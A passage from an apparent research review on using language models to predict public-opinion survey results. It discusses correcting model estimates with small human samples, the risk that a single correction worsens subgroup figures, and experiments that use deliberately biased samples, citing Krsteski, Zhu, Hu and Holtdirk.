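| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86% | 19% | 3.5% |
| Prompted with demographic traits | 56% | 11% | 4.3% |
| Prompted with a persona based on past answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% |

Krsteski and colleagues report that errors without correction ranged from 24% to 86%. The 24% comes from a simple baseline that used no language model. It used the previous day's food intake for the health survey and random answers for the other two tasks. The lowest error from a language model was 35%.

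Most of the improvement came from the 100 people's answers. The tuned weights on the model's predictions averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates relied mainly on the human answers. Across methods and tasks, adding the model increased the effective sample size by 1% to 14%, the equivalent of surveying 101 to 114 people instead of 100. Giving the predictions full weight made the estimates less precise than those from the 100 people alone.

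The experiment also had an ideal sample for the correction. The researchers drew the 100 people from the survey's own respondents, whose average served as the "true" one. Any bias in the American Trends Panel therefore affected both the correction and the "true" average, so it could not show up as an error. Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that they treated survey answers as true and assumed simple random sampling, and that real surveys have nonresponse and selection bias.

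Their results help researchers decide how to divide human answers between training the model and correcting it. With 1,000 answers, the error was lowest when 200 went to training and 800 to correction.

### Corrections for subgroups

A correction that works for the whole population can make a subgroup's figures worse. In the health survey, one overall correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

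Suppose a model underestimates support by 20 points among Republicans and overestimates it by 4 points among Democrats, and the groups are equal in size. The model is 8 points too low on average, so an overall correction adds 8 points to both groups. Its estimates are then 12 points too low for Republicans and 12 points too high for Democrats, so the gap between the parties is still off by 24 points.

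Mozer makes the same argument about the groups in an experiment and recommends correcting each one separately. Collecting more answers does not remove this bias if everyone gets the same correction. For a benchmark like OpinionQA, with 60 groups, separate corrections would require a random sample with enough people in every group, which is hardest to get for small groups.

### Using a biased human sample

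Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tested what happens when the human sample used for correction is deliberately unrepresentative. They took three experiments on foreign-policy decisions, drew samples with, for example, too many conservatives or too many educated people, and used them to estimate the results for all participants. Adding GPT-4o's predictions increased the error at every sample size, from 0.185 to 0.221 with 5% of the participants and from 0.027 to 0.034 with 75%.

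Sample bias is probably not the main reason the error rose when Zhu and colleagues gave the predictions full weight. The error also rose in samples with no deliberate skew, from 0.151 to 0.184 with 10% of the participants. Tuning the weight lowered it to 0.150, hardly better than using no model. The researchers suggest that the experimental effects may have been similar in all groups, leaving little bias to correct. Opinions differ more between groups than such effects do, so the test is weak evidence about answer shares.

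Another approach is to train a model on the biased sample and rely on its general knowledge to predict the answers of people the sample leaves out. Holtdirk and colleagues compared this with other methods in their study of the German election. They fine-tuned language models on samples of only students (6% of the respondents), only Thuringians (5%) or only unemployed people (2%), trained conventional classifiers on the same samples, and prompted GPT-4o without fine-tuning it.

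Fine-tuned models did best in the first two cases. When trained on students, the larger ones predicted the national vote shares more accurately than GPT-4o or the classifiers, whose total variation distances were about 0.30 to 0.35 when party identification was an input. When trained on Thuringians, the largest fine-tuned model was best at predicting individual votes, but its vote shares were only about as accurate as the classifiers'. When the training sample was the unemployed, GPT-4o did slightly better than the fine-tuned models without any training. That sample was the smallest and the most unusual, so the results don't show whether its size or its makeup mattered more.

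Reweighting the training data to resemble the electorate gave the classifiers mixed results and did not close the gap. This suggests that the fine-tuned models benefited from information about German voters that the samples did not contain.

However, Holtdirk and colleagues created their samples artificially, by selecting respondents from a random, face-to-face survey. Even the students were therefore people who had agreed to an interview, not volunteers who had signed up for a panel. The "truth" also came from a survey, since it was based on what other respondents said about their own votes.

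Even if the method works, the model fills the gaps with its own assumptions about the missing people, so other models could score well on a benchmark by matching those assumptions. Respondents who use chatbots create the same problem.
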